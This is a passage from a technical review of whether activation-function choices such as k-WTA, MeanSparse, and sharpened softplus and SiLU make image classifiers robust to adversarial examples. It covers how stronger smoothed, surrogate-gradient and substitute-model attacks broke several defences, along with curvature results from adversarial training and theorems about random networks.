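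Their other explanation is more convincing. The training loss is a sum over many images, and one update to the weights changes the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps almost disappear in the total. The loss they plotted during training was indeed largely smooth. Attackers can smooth the loss in the same way, by averaging it over many slightly different versions of a single image.

### The reported gains

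Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each activation function and attacked each network at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031, or about 8/255. They used PGD, MIM (a version of PGD with momentum), the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool, and a transfer attack from another network. The last column gives the accuracy under whichever attack worked best.

| Training | Activation function | Natural accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
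|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% |

The gains appeared with every training method, but the lower ratio reduced natural accuracy by three to five points. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial training gave 56.9% robust accuracy with k-WTA and 42.7% with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at a ratio of about 0.1, and both robust and natural accuracy fell sharply below that. This fits the theory, in which a smaller ratio makes the jumps larger but less dense.

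Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences of this kind. They argued that it would fail against k-WTA because they knew of no smooth approximation to the function, and the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. They also checked for one of the usual warning signs, transfer attacks that are stronger than white-box attacks, and found that transfer attacks from an independently trained copy were weaker.

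That check could not have revealed much. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. To contradict the 13.1% figure, a transfer attack would have had to fool the network on more than 87% of the images. The original tests also left out score-based and decision-based attacks, and the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts.

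### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead over the next-best class while moving an image in a random direction. As the image changed by only 0.1%, the lead stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there and jumped again. Each gradient describes only one of these plateaus, which is too small for the gradient to help an attacker.

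The trend across many plateaus is useful, and a smoothed version of the loss reveals it:

$$\bar L(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ was 8/255, the same as the attack limit. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradient estimates over 20,000 random changes, in pairs of $\delta$ and $-\delta$, then moved the picture in the resulting direction. After 100 steps, the ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 0.16%. (They quote the original claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%, slightly less than the figure in the table.) The method resembles averaging over a random defence, except that k-WTA isn't random and the attacker supplies the noise.

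It matters how the attacker averages. The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print adds up gradients, but their text describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences in the loss. For a smooth function the two methods agree in the limit, but for a function with jumps they may not. In the four-output example, the sum doesn't change with the third output below 2.00 and has a slope of 4 above it. Averaging the slopes between 1.49 and 2.49 gives about +2, which misses the jump and has the wrong sign. Comparing the sums at the two ends, 21 and 12.96, gives about −8. The corresponding estimate for a whole picture is

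$$\nabla \bar L(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\delta\,\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\big)\Big].$$

It uses only values of the loss, so the jumps count towards the result instead of hiding it.

The attack evaluates the network two million times per picture, compared with a few dozen times in the original tests. But a defence described as robust to white-box attacks has to hold however long the attacker works, and adversarial examples existed for almost every picture here.

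### Why adversarial training got worse

With ReLU, the adversarially trained network had kept 43.6% accuracy. Adding k-WTA therefore destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

The likely cause is that the jumps also defeat the attack used in training. PGD wanders between plateaus and often returns an image hardly more harmful than one with random noise, so the network is rarely trained on the changes that a better attack would find. Athalye and colleagues had already found that another defence weakened adversarial training.

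Training against the averaged attack instead, with ten steps per image, would take 200,000 network evaluations per image in each epoch, compared with ten for ordinary PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these large jumps could also produce mistakes close to a picture that the same network with ReLU would classify correctly and with high confidence. If so, k-WTA would add new adversarial examples as well as hiding existing ones.

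### Learning from the network's answers

An attacker who can't see inside the network can train a substitute for it. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences this way. The attacker sends training pictures to the defended network, records the labels it returns, and trains an ordinary convolutional network on them. The attacker then adds altered pictures, requests their labels, and repeats the process before computing adversarial examples on the substitute and trying them on the real network. The queries only provide labels for training, so this is a transfer attack, but the substitute is built with more information about the defended network.

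Mahmood and colleagues used ResNet56 without adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under untargeted MIM, depending on how much of the original training data the attacker had:

| Attacker's information | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| All training data, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 1% of the data, with queries | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% of the data, with queries | 59.7% | 33.9% |
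| 50% of the data, with queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| All training data, with queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The k-WTA network was never clearly better than the undefended network, and it was much worse when the attacker had queries and a reasonable amount of data. Mahmood and colleagues blame its natural accuracy, which was about five points lower, and attribute that to differences between two software libraries. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap under attack was as large as 26 points with queries and disappeared without them, although each network's natural accuracy was the same in both tests. Extra mistakes created by the jumps are one possible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate them.

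The results also cast doubt on the original transfer tests, in which an ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 62.6% accuracy and its ReLU counterpart only 18.9%. Xiao and colleagues computed the adversarial examples for those tests on VGG19, a ReLU network. The ReLU target probably resembles VGG19 more closely than the k-WTA network does, so the same images would fool it more easily.

### Random, stepped and bounded functions

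Several other activation functions depend on randomness, jumps or flat stretches. Stochastic activation pruning, from 2018, keeps a random selection of a layer's values $h_1,\dots,h_N$. It makes a fixed number of draws, in each of which value $j$ has a probability of

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_i |h_i|},$$

sets the values that were never drawn to zero, and enlarges the others to compensate. Its inventors added it to networks that were already trained and reported better accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random selections at each step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031. Adversarial examples computed on a less sparse version of the network also worked against this defence. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether the same trick would break k-WTA, but leave it as an exercise.

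Local winner-takes-all divides a layer into small groups and passes on only the largest value in each. Its inventors wanted to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Xiao and colleagues found it less robust than k-WTA. Other researchers proposed a stochastic version as a defence, which draws each group's winner at random. For example, softmax would give values of 2 and 1 winning probabilities of 73% and 27%. As with pruning, a robustness figure for the stochastic version means little unless the attacker averages over many draws.

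Quantised activations round every value to one of a few levels, which can absorb small changes. If the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, values of 0.30 and 0.26 both become 0.5. But 0.24 becomes 0, so lowering a value by 0.06, from 0.30 to 0.24, lowers the output by 0.5. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that this amplification can make ordinary quantised networks more vulnerable, and limited the Lipschitz constant during training to prevent it. *Improved Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) traced the apparent robustness of quantised networks to vanishing gradients. Rescaling the network's outputs brought the attack's success rate close to 100%.

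JumpReLU sets every value up to a threshold $\kappa$ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so its output jumps by $\kappa$ at the threshold. With $\kappa = 0$ it is ordinary ReLU. It was proposed in 2019 as a replacement for ReLU in networks that are already trained. A higher threshold makes the network more robust to standard attacks but less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Unlike k-WTA, JumpReLU has an obvious continuous substitute, since an attacker could use ReLU's slope on the backward pass.

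Two further functions limit how strongly a unit can respond:

$$\text{bounded ReLU: } \min\big(\max(0,z),\,t\big) \qquad\qquad \text{tent: } \max\big(0,\,\delta-|z|\big)$$

Bounded ReLU stops rising at $t$, so a large build-up of small changes can't pass through. The tent function peaks at an input of zero and outputs zero for inputs more than $\delta$ away, which resembles the radial basis function units that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. Both functions have the same Lipschitz constant as ReLU, which is 1, and both have flat stretches where the gradient is zero. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke a defence that combined bounded ReLU with training on noisy images, using changes only slightly larger than those needed for an undefended network.

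There is no widely known attack designed specifically for JumpReLU, tent activations or the stochastic version of local winner-takes-all, so their reported gains have not been put to the kind of test that k-WTA failed.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) starts from a network that adversarial training has already made robust, and adds an operator alongside its activation functions without further training. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each feature channel inside the network over the training images. The operator then removes small deviations from the mean:

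$$M(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha s,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that these small deviations contribute little to natural accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. If $\mu$ is 2, $s$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2, so moving a value from 2.02 to 2.08 does not change the output. But moving it from 2.08 to 2.12 changes the output by 0.12, three times the change to the input, so the operator can amplify a change as well as absorb one.

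MeanSparse first raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet. The gains were modest, but the results set records. When later applied to a stronger network, MeanSparse achieved the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks use exact gradients, and the operator's slope is zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean. The attacks therefore get no information about those features, even if a slightly larger change would push them out of the flat zone. RobustBench also gives a result for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with a surrogate gradient for the operator. Its RobustBench counterpart for CIFAR-100 has the same comparison for a different network:

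| Dataset | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The apparent gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points become losses of 0.6 and 0.4 points. These losses are small and natural accuracy hardly changes, so MeanSparse does little harm to a network that is already robust. Unlike k-WTA, it can't spoil adversarial training, because the defender adds it afterwards. But the surrogate-gradient figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy because, as far as the leaderboard shows, nobody tuned the two attacks beyond replacing the gradient.

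The original CIFAR-10 record used a different network, so the correction doesn't carry over exactly. But the record's gain was only one point, and exact gradients could account for all of it. The ImageNet gain of 0.08 points is equivalent to four of the 5,000 images in RobustBench's test set.

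## Do smoother activation functions improve adversarial training?

Smoother activation functions seem to improve adversarial training by up to about three percentage points on CIFAR-10, as long as they still bend almost as sharply as ReLU. Gentler functions, such as the ordinary form of SiLU, usually do worse than ReLU on that dataset. Unlike k-WTA, smooth functions give an attacker better gradients, so masking is less likely to explain these gains. A bigger problem is that the gains are often smaller than the differences caused by papers using different training recipes.

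### Two gradients in every training step

Each step of adversarial training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, to find the attack, and with respect to the weights, to update them. Both calculations multiply by the slopes of the activation functions, and ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is −0.01 for some picture, the slope is 0, so the pixel gradient doesn't show that raising the input by 0.02 would switch the unit on. That picture also contributes nothing to the update of the unit's weights.

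Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha z}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the function's slope is 0.48 at an input of −0.01 and 0.52 at 0.01, so the unit contributes to both gradients on either side of zero.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested whether this matters on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 against one-step PGD at an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 and measured its robust accuracy against 200-step PGD. The network always used ReLU to compute its outputs. They changed only the slope used in the backward pass, from ReLU's to softplus's.

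| Where training used the softplus slope | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks were ordinary ReLU networks, so the gain of 3.9 points must come from better training. More computation could achieve part of the same gain. Training the baseline against two attack steps instead of one raised its robust accuracy by 0.6 points, although training it for twice as long lowered its robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

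Robust accuracy rose further when the forward pass also used smooth functions, reaching 38.7% with softplus at $\alpha = 10$ and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid. A smooth function that, like ReLU, outputs zero for all negative inputs reached 40.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on how a function treats negative inputs.

Xie and colleagues also added a kink to a smooth function, ELU. It equals $z$ for positive inputs and $a(e^z-1)$ for negative ones, and is smooth only at $a = 1$. Raising $a$ to 2 reduced robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a variant that stays smooth lost only half a point. The kink may not explain the whole difference, because at $a = 2$ ELU's slope just below zero is also 2. ELU therefore stretches small changes there, which the smooth variant never does.

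The attack seems to have been strong enough, since accuracy with SiLU fell only from 43.7% after 10 steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. But the results did not carry over fully to CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU, another smooth function, gained 0.7, while SiLU and ELU did clearly worse than ReLU. The SiLU network also made more mistakes on its training images, so overfitting did not cause its lower accuracy.

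### How sharply each function bends

Smoothness only means that the slope has no jumps. The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes, and researchers often call its maximum the function's curvature.

| Function | Formula | Maximum second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | infinite (the slope jumps) |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^z)$ | 0.25 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | $z/(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.5 |
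| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | 0.80 |
| Softplus with sharpness $\alpha$ | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha z})$ | $\alpha/4$ |
| SiLU with sharpness $\alpha$ | $z/(1+e^{-\alpha z})$ | $\alpha/2$ |

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. The slope of every function in the table goes from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right, so a larger maximum means that the slope makes this change over a narrower range of inputs. The slope of ordinary softplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between inputs of −2.2 and 2.2. With $\alpha = 28$, which gives a maximum of 7, it does so between −0.08 and 0.08.

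Changing $\alpha$ doesn't change which functions a network can compute. A network of softplus units with parameter $\alpha$ computes the same function as one of ordinary softplus units with the incoming weights and biases multiplied by $\alpha$ and the outgoing weights divided by $\alpha$. The same is true of SiLU. So if one value of $\alpha$ gives better results than another, it must be because training finds some solutions more easily, for instance because it starts with small weights and penalises large ones.

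### Less overfitting, but not more robustness

During adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but often peaks and then falls on test images. This is called robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla et al. (2021) found that the choice of activation function strongly affects robust overfitting.

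They gave a theoretical reason to prefer low curvature. Suppose an attacker has to raise a score by 1 to change the label, and the score initially rises by 1 per unit of distance that the picture moves. If the score follows a straight line, the attacker has to move the picture by 1. If the score curves upwards with a second derivative of 4, moving it by 0.5 is enough, because $0.5 + \frac{1}{2}\times 4\times 0.5^2 = 1$. In a two-layer network, this second derivative is proportional to that of the activation function, if everything else stays the same.

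In their experiments, however, everything else did not stay the same. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD and tested it with 20 steps and five restarts at 8/255. These are the robust accuracies at the end of training for SiLU with different values of $\alpha$, and for ReLU:

| Function | Maximum second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
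| SiLU, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| SiLU, $\alpha = 2$ | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| SiLU, $\alpha = 4$ | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| SiLU, $\alpha = 10$ | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.5% | 49.3% |

Low curvature reduces overfitting in the sense that it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, which is 7 points for ordinary SiLU and 33 for ReLU. But the gap is narrower almost entirely because accuracy on the training images is lower. Test accuracy rises with curvature up to the sharpest SiLU in the table.

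Early stopping removes most of the remaining advantage of gentle functions. On CIFAR-10, the best version of the ReLU network reached 51.1% and that of the SiLU network 49.4%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was far ahead at the end of training (24.3% against 18.8%), but with early stopping the two were level. SiLU is therefore useful mainly for training to the end without checking when performance peaks.

Smoothness itself had little to do with the overfitting. Leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is $k$ instead of zero, has a kink, but its gap was only 4 points with $k = 0.5$. LiSHT, $z\tanh z$, is smooth, but its gap was 45 points, more than ReLU's. LiSHT's slope goes from −1 to 1, twice the change in ReLU's, while the slope of leaky ReLU with $k = 0.5$ changes half as much as ReLU's. Singla and colleagues used this total change as their measure of curvature for functions with a kink. By the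 other measure, the maximum second derivative, leaky ReLU's curvature is infinite, so papers that seem to disagree about curvature may be using different measures.

### Letting training choose the shape

Training can also adjust the activation function along with the weights. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tests this with several functions, each with one or two trainable parameters shared by the whole network. A 2022 revision uses a better-tuned baseline.

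In the revised version, Dai and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed activation shapes. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about 48% with ReLU, 47.5% with ordinary SiLU and 44% with ordinary softplus, but exceeded 49% with the best sharper versions of SiLU and softplus. When they learned the shape parameter $\alpha$ during training, its final values were 9.4 to 10.9 for SiLU and 27 to 40 for softplus, which correspond to maximum second derivatives between 4.7 and 9.9.

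The learned shape isn't necessarily the most robust one, because training adjusts $\alpha$ to reduce the loss on the training images. When $\alpha$ was fixed, the best value for SiLU was apparently about 5, half the learned value. For a leaky ReLU with a learnable slope, the most robust shape was ordinary ReLU, but training moved the slope away from that shape and produced a less robust network.

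Without extra training data, the gains were small. The best learnable function added 1.2 points to ResNet-18 and 0.8 points to WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper residual network. With six million synthetic pictures, a function called PSSiLU added 4.5 and 2.7 points. PSSiLU is an adjustable SiLU with a second number, $\beta$, that controls the response to negative inputs. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid, it is

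$$z\,\frac{\sigma(\alpha z)-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

These larger gains are hard to attribute to the function's shape. In the 2021 experiments, training drove $\beta$ to zero, which turns PSSiLU back into the adjustable SiLU. Yet with the synthetic images, the ResNet-18 trained with PSSiLU was 3 points more robust than the one trained with the adjustable SiLU from the start. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helped training reach a better solution. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table gives only one result for each network.

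The change in the baseline between the two versions is also instructive. Without extra data, the ReLU version of ResNet-18 went from 44.6% to 48.5% and that of WRN-28-10 from 46.0% to 52.0%, although the activation function was the same. Both increases are much larger than anything a new activation function achieved on the same data. The 2021 gain of 2.28 points for PSSiLU on WRN-28-10 became a loss of half a point against the better baseline. (The text of the 2022 version still gives the old gain.)

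### An optimum between 4 and 10

A group at Tsinghua University has since taken up the same functions under new names. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, define their activation function as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{-\alpha z}\big)+z,$$

which is algebraically the same as softplus with sharpness $\alpha$. What they add is a clip that limits the input to between $-\gamma/\alpha$ and $\gamma/\alpha$. Their theory concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. They show that the clip lowers an upper bound on this complexity, which should help the network generalise.

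On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the best setting ($\alpha = 36$, with a maximum second derivative of 9) reached 51.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. But $\gamma$ stayed fixed at about 67, so raising $\alpha$ from 5 to 36 also tightened the clip from 13.3 to 1.85. The experiment can't show whether the sharper bend or the tighter clip helped. Like bounded ReLU, the clipped function has no slope beyond its limits, so the attack is worth repeating with a surrogate gradient that ignores the clip.

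The comparison also used one run for each value of $\alpha$ and the best of three runs for each baseline. Choosing the best of many $\alpha$ values inflates its score, though probably not by 2 points. If all 46 whole numbers from 5 to 50 had one run each and $\alpha$ made no difference, scores would need a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs to produce that lead.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) dropped the clip and varied the curvature more systematically. It compared softplus, SiLU and a third function built from them, with maximum second derivatives from below 1 to 50. The three functions gave different robust accuracies at the same $\alpha$, but nearly the same accuracy at the same maximum second derivative, up to about 15. Robust accuracy peaked at a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10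 for two network sizes, three kinds of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

At a maximum of 7, the three functions reached 54.5% to 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, compared with 51.7% for GELU, 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for ordinary SiLU. Each setting had only one run, but the three-point lead is unlikely to be luck, because three separately trained networks scored within 0.3 points of each other. The standard functions were at a disadvantage, though, because nobody tuned their sharpness.

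These papers all studied softplus and SiLU with adjustable sharpness, so their results are easier to reconcile than you would expect from their titles. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The first row is for PGD with early stopping, and the other rows are for AutoAttack.

| Study | ReLU | Ordinary SiLU | Sharper function | Its maximum second derivative |
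|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, 2021 | 51.1% | 49.4% | 51.4% | 5 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2022 | 48.5% | 47.4% | 49.6% | 4.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | 49.8% | 47.5% or 49.4% | 52.0% | 9 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | 51.4% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 7 |

(The 2025 paper gives two different figures for SiLU.) In every row, ordinary SiLU is less robust than ReLU and the sharper function is more robust. The first two rows come from other research groups and predate the claim about 4 to 10, which makes the pattern more convincing. The gain varies from 0.3 to 3.4 points, so it depends on the training recipe. The largest gain came with a method that relies on data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training pictures. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that adjustable functions gain more with extra data, but it could be a coincidence.

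Other properties besides curvature also matter. ELU has a maximum second derivative of 1, higher than GELU's, but reached only 43.1% in the 2026 experiments. The optimum may not hold for ImageNet, which the 2026 study did not include. In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, softplus with a maximum of 2.5 gained less than SiLU with 0.5, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. This may be because they trained with a one-step attack, which works best when the loss is nearly linear.

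### Why there might be an optimum

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline on either side of the optimum to two effects. If the function bends too gently, the network is nearly linear and can't represent complex enough functions. Bending too sharply turns the loss into a steep-sided valley in weight space, which earlier research associates with poor performance on new data.

Their derivation for the second effect is simplest in a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. Let $w$ be the weight from an input $x$ to a hidden unit, $z$ the total input to that unit, and $v$ its outgoing weight. Then

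$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the activation function. The second term grows with the curvature of the function and with the size of the error, and errors are usually large in adversarial training. When they measured the typical size of these second derivatives in a real network, it was lowest for functions with a maximum between 4 and 10.

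This matches the optimum for robust accuracy, but the networks in that measurement had been trained on unaltered images. The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying $w$ and the unit's bias by 10 and compensating in the activation function and $v$ leaves the network's output unchanged, but divides the second derivative with respect to $w$ by 100. A flatter loss by this measure may therefore reflect only a different scale of weights.

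The first effect has a similar problem. A network with gentle softplus units can express everything that one with sharp units can if its weights are large enough. Natural accuracy fell when the maximum was below 4, but this suggests that training fails to reach those weights, not that the network lacks the capacity.

### Results that depend on the attack

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, however, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven activation functions under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and recommended ReLU as the best compromise between natural and robust accuracy. With a fixed learning rate, robust accuracy was 68.0% for ReLU, 38.3% for GELU and 38.9% for SiLU.

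These figures are for FGSM, and the researchers added random noise to each attacked image before classifying it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attacker's limit of 0.031, so it could disrupt a perturbation computed without it. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noise samples. In another of the paper's experiments, a network trained across ten simulated clients kept 77% accuracy under PGD but only 51.5% under FGSM. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes many, so a 25-point gap in FGSM's favour means that the PGD attack wasn't working properly.

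The ranking is also unstable. When the learning rate decreased during training, ReLU's robust accuracy fell to 50.7% and softplus ranked first with 58.9%. An apparently identical ReLU experiment elsewhere in the paper gave 56.0%. Because the attack was weak and results differed by around 5 points between runs, the study is not good evidence for or against ReLU.

*SPARTA* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) multiplies ReLU's output by a learned mask. A small extra network computes the mask from all the values in a layer, giving each value a weight between 0 and 1. The mask is meant to suppress values that an attack has corrupted. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 50 steps of targeted PGD from 24.4% to 27.5%. ELU reached 27.0% without an extra network.

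Guo and colleagues say that the mask works partly by shrinking the gradients that reach the attacker, which is a form of gradient masking. The attack also had not converged, since ReLU's accuracy fell from 31.1% to 24.4% between 30 and 50 steps. A simple way to check whether the 3-point gain is real would be to treat the mask as a constant on the backward pass, or ignore it there. Without adversarial training, 50-step PGD fooled the masked network on every image.

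That last result is a reason to doubt *SARAF*, an automated search for activation functions that are robust without adversarial training. It reports large gains, but under weaker attacks than AutoAttack. In their 2021 version, Dai and colleagues used a weak attack to compare functions in ordinarily trained networks, because they expected a strong one to leave no robustness to compare. Functions with positive outputs for negative inputs did better under this attack. In the revised version, which used adversarial training and AutoAttack, these functions did worse than ReLU. A search based on weak attacks can therefore select the wrong function.

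### Compared with more data and larger networks

The experiments of Dai and colleagues allow a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, because they varied the activation function, the amount of data and the network size within one study. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network and training data | ReLU | Best learnable function | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | 48.5% | 49.6% | 1.2 points |
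| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | 52.0% | 52.7% | 0.8 points |
| ResNet-18, plus synthetic pictures | 53.7% | 58.2% | 4.5 points |
| WRN-28-10, plus synthetic pictures | 59.3% | 62.0% | 2.7 points |

With ReLU, the six million synthetic pictures added 5.2 points to the smaller network and 7.3 to the larger one. Switching to the larger network, which has 25 million more parameters, added 3.5 points without the synthetic pictures and 5.6 with them. Changing the activation function had the smallest effect in nearly every comparison, but it added only two parameters. When both networks trained with the synthetic pictures, this change gave the smaller network most of the benefit of the larger one.

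On ImageNet the activation function mattered more. Replacing ReLU with SiLU added 9.3 points to ResNet-50, while making the ReLU network three times as deep added 6.4. But the advantage of SiLU shrank to 4.9 points when Xie and colleagues made the network deeper and wider and used larger images. Singla and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10, SiLU helped narrow networks but not very wide ones. The largest networks therefore probably gain less than ResNet-18 does.

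The 62.0% network of Dai and colleagues led its size category on RobustBench at the time. The best result for CIFAR-10 is now almost 12 points higher, and the leading networks in 2026 appear to use ordinary SiLU. If so, high robust accuracy doesn't require a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10. These networks might still improve with a sharper function. In the experiments with synthetic pictures, ordinary SiLU gave WRN-28-10 55.1%, and making its sharpness trainable raised this to 60.4%.

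## What can be proved about activation functions and robustness?

A network with random weights has adversarial examples close to most inputs, for almost any continuous activation function. A designer can guarantee robustness by controlling the network's Lipschitz constant. The activation function then matters a great deal, because ReLU makes the guaranteed radius much smaller than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees still cover far fewer images than the best adversarially trained networks classify correctly under attack.

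### Networks with random weights

A linear classifier with random Gaussian weights $w$ labels a picture $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The picture's distance from the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for an input of $d$ numbers. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture this is 0.5, the same as the usual $L_2$ limit on adversarial perturbations.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that many random ReLU networks have adversarial examples at about the same distance, and that an attacker can find them by following the gradient in small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, needed only one step. Their network has $k$ hidden units with an activation function $\psi$, random weights $w_j$ and random signs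 $a_j$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt d.$$

Suppose $\psi$ is smooth, meaning here that it isn't constant and that both $\psi$ and its derivative are Lipschitz. Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, one step along the gradient of length at most $C\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ changes the sign of $f$. Since $C$ depends only on $\psi$, the step becomes tiny compared with $\|x\|$ as $d$ grows.

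This is because the network is nearly linear at this scale. Both $f(x)$ and the length of its gradient are around 1, while the second derivative is around $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 3{,}072$, a step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by roughly 2%, ignoring constants and logarithms. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but such a step in a typical direction switches only about 0.6% of the units on or off. This supports the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, at least for random weights.

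*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) later extended the result to deeper ReLU networks. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed the upper limit on width.

| Theorem | Activation function | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | each layer much narrower than the one before | fixed |
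| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | less than exponential in $d$ | two layers |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | from about $d\log^2 d$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | two layers |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | no exponential gap between the narrowest and widest layers | fixed |
| Montanari and Wu | almost any continuous function | any width that grows with $d$ | fixed |

These theorems apply to inputs with very many dimensions. If all the constants were 1, the theorem for two-layer ReLU networks would require at least 198,000 hidden units and at most 83 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so no network could meet its conditions.

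The last theorem in the table covers softplus, SiLU, bounded ReLU and the tent function, but not functions with jumps, such as JumpReLU and k-WTA. Robustness also depends on the scale of the input. If every unit outputs zero for values below 1, a very faint image activates none of them, and small changes to it have no effect. But the network then gives the same output for every faint image.

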